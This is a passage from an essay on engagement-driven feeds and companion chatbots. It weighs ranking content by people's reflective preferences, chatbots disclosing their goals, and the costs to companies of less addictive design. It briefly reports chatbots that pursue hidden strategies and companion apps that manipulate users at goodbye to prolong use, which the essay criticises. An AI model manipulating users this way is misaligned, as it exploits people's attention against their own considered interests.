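A rule based on reflection may hold people to the answers they give when they are thinking about what they ought to want. Someone who says on a Sunday morning that they want documentaries might want a funny dog video on Tuesday night after a bad day at work, and it is hard to see why the earlier answer should take priority. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives this objection some support. Plenty of people would presumably say that they ought to read more news, yet feeds with added news made people's experiences slightly worse.

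The objection is strong against a system that applies general answers to every clip, but weaker if the system asks about the evening as a whole. Most people who reflect on their Tuesday evenings will want some silly clips in them, and may only want the clips to end by eleven. Letting people change their minds also helps, provided the app doesn't persuade them to. Yun and colleagues suggest something similar for chatbots, which could disclose their current goals on request and let the user adjust them. When the researchers revealed their own chatbot's hidden strategies, some participants felt more in control, but for others the disclosure spoiled the companion.

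What people would choose on reflection also depends on what else is available. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues followed used a chatbot because they had no therapist, or for conversations that seemed too small to bring to a friend. Many would say yes if asked whether they would rather talk to a person. But if a chatbot cut conversations short because of that answer, they would lose the support they had without gaining a person to talk to. The chatbot should instead consider whether someone wants this conversation given their actual alternatives, and a good chatbot would also try to improve those alternatives.

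### Would a company that followed the rules lose its users?

A company that adopts such a rule alone may lose people's time to a rival that doesn't. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggests that some improvements can be made with almost no loss to the company, but its rankings weren't designed to reduce unwanted use. If self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, as *Digital Addiction* estimates, then a feed that perfectly matched people's considered preferences might lose nearly a third of its viewing time and a good part of its advertising revenue.

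A company might recover some of that loss. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users eventually abandon an app whose pull makes it not worth opening, so an app with less pull could keep customers that its rival loses. Shorter visits are also less of a threat to a subscription business than to one that sells advertisements. But some tactics don't drive users away. Judging by the farewell experiments, a company that stopped promising users one more thing as they said goodbye would lose usage time without gaining loyalty.

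Companies will therefore probably first adopt the rules that reduce engagement least. Letting people say goodbye loses a companion app a minute or so of use per conversation, and obeying a time limit loses nothing when the user never sets one. Following users' considered preferences would reduce engagement far more, and a company is more likely to accept that loss if its rivals have to bear it too. The off switch in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would spread the loss across companies, but only for people who use it.
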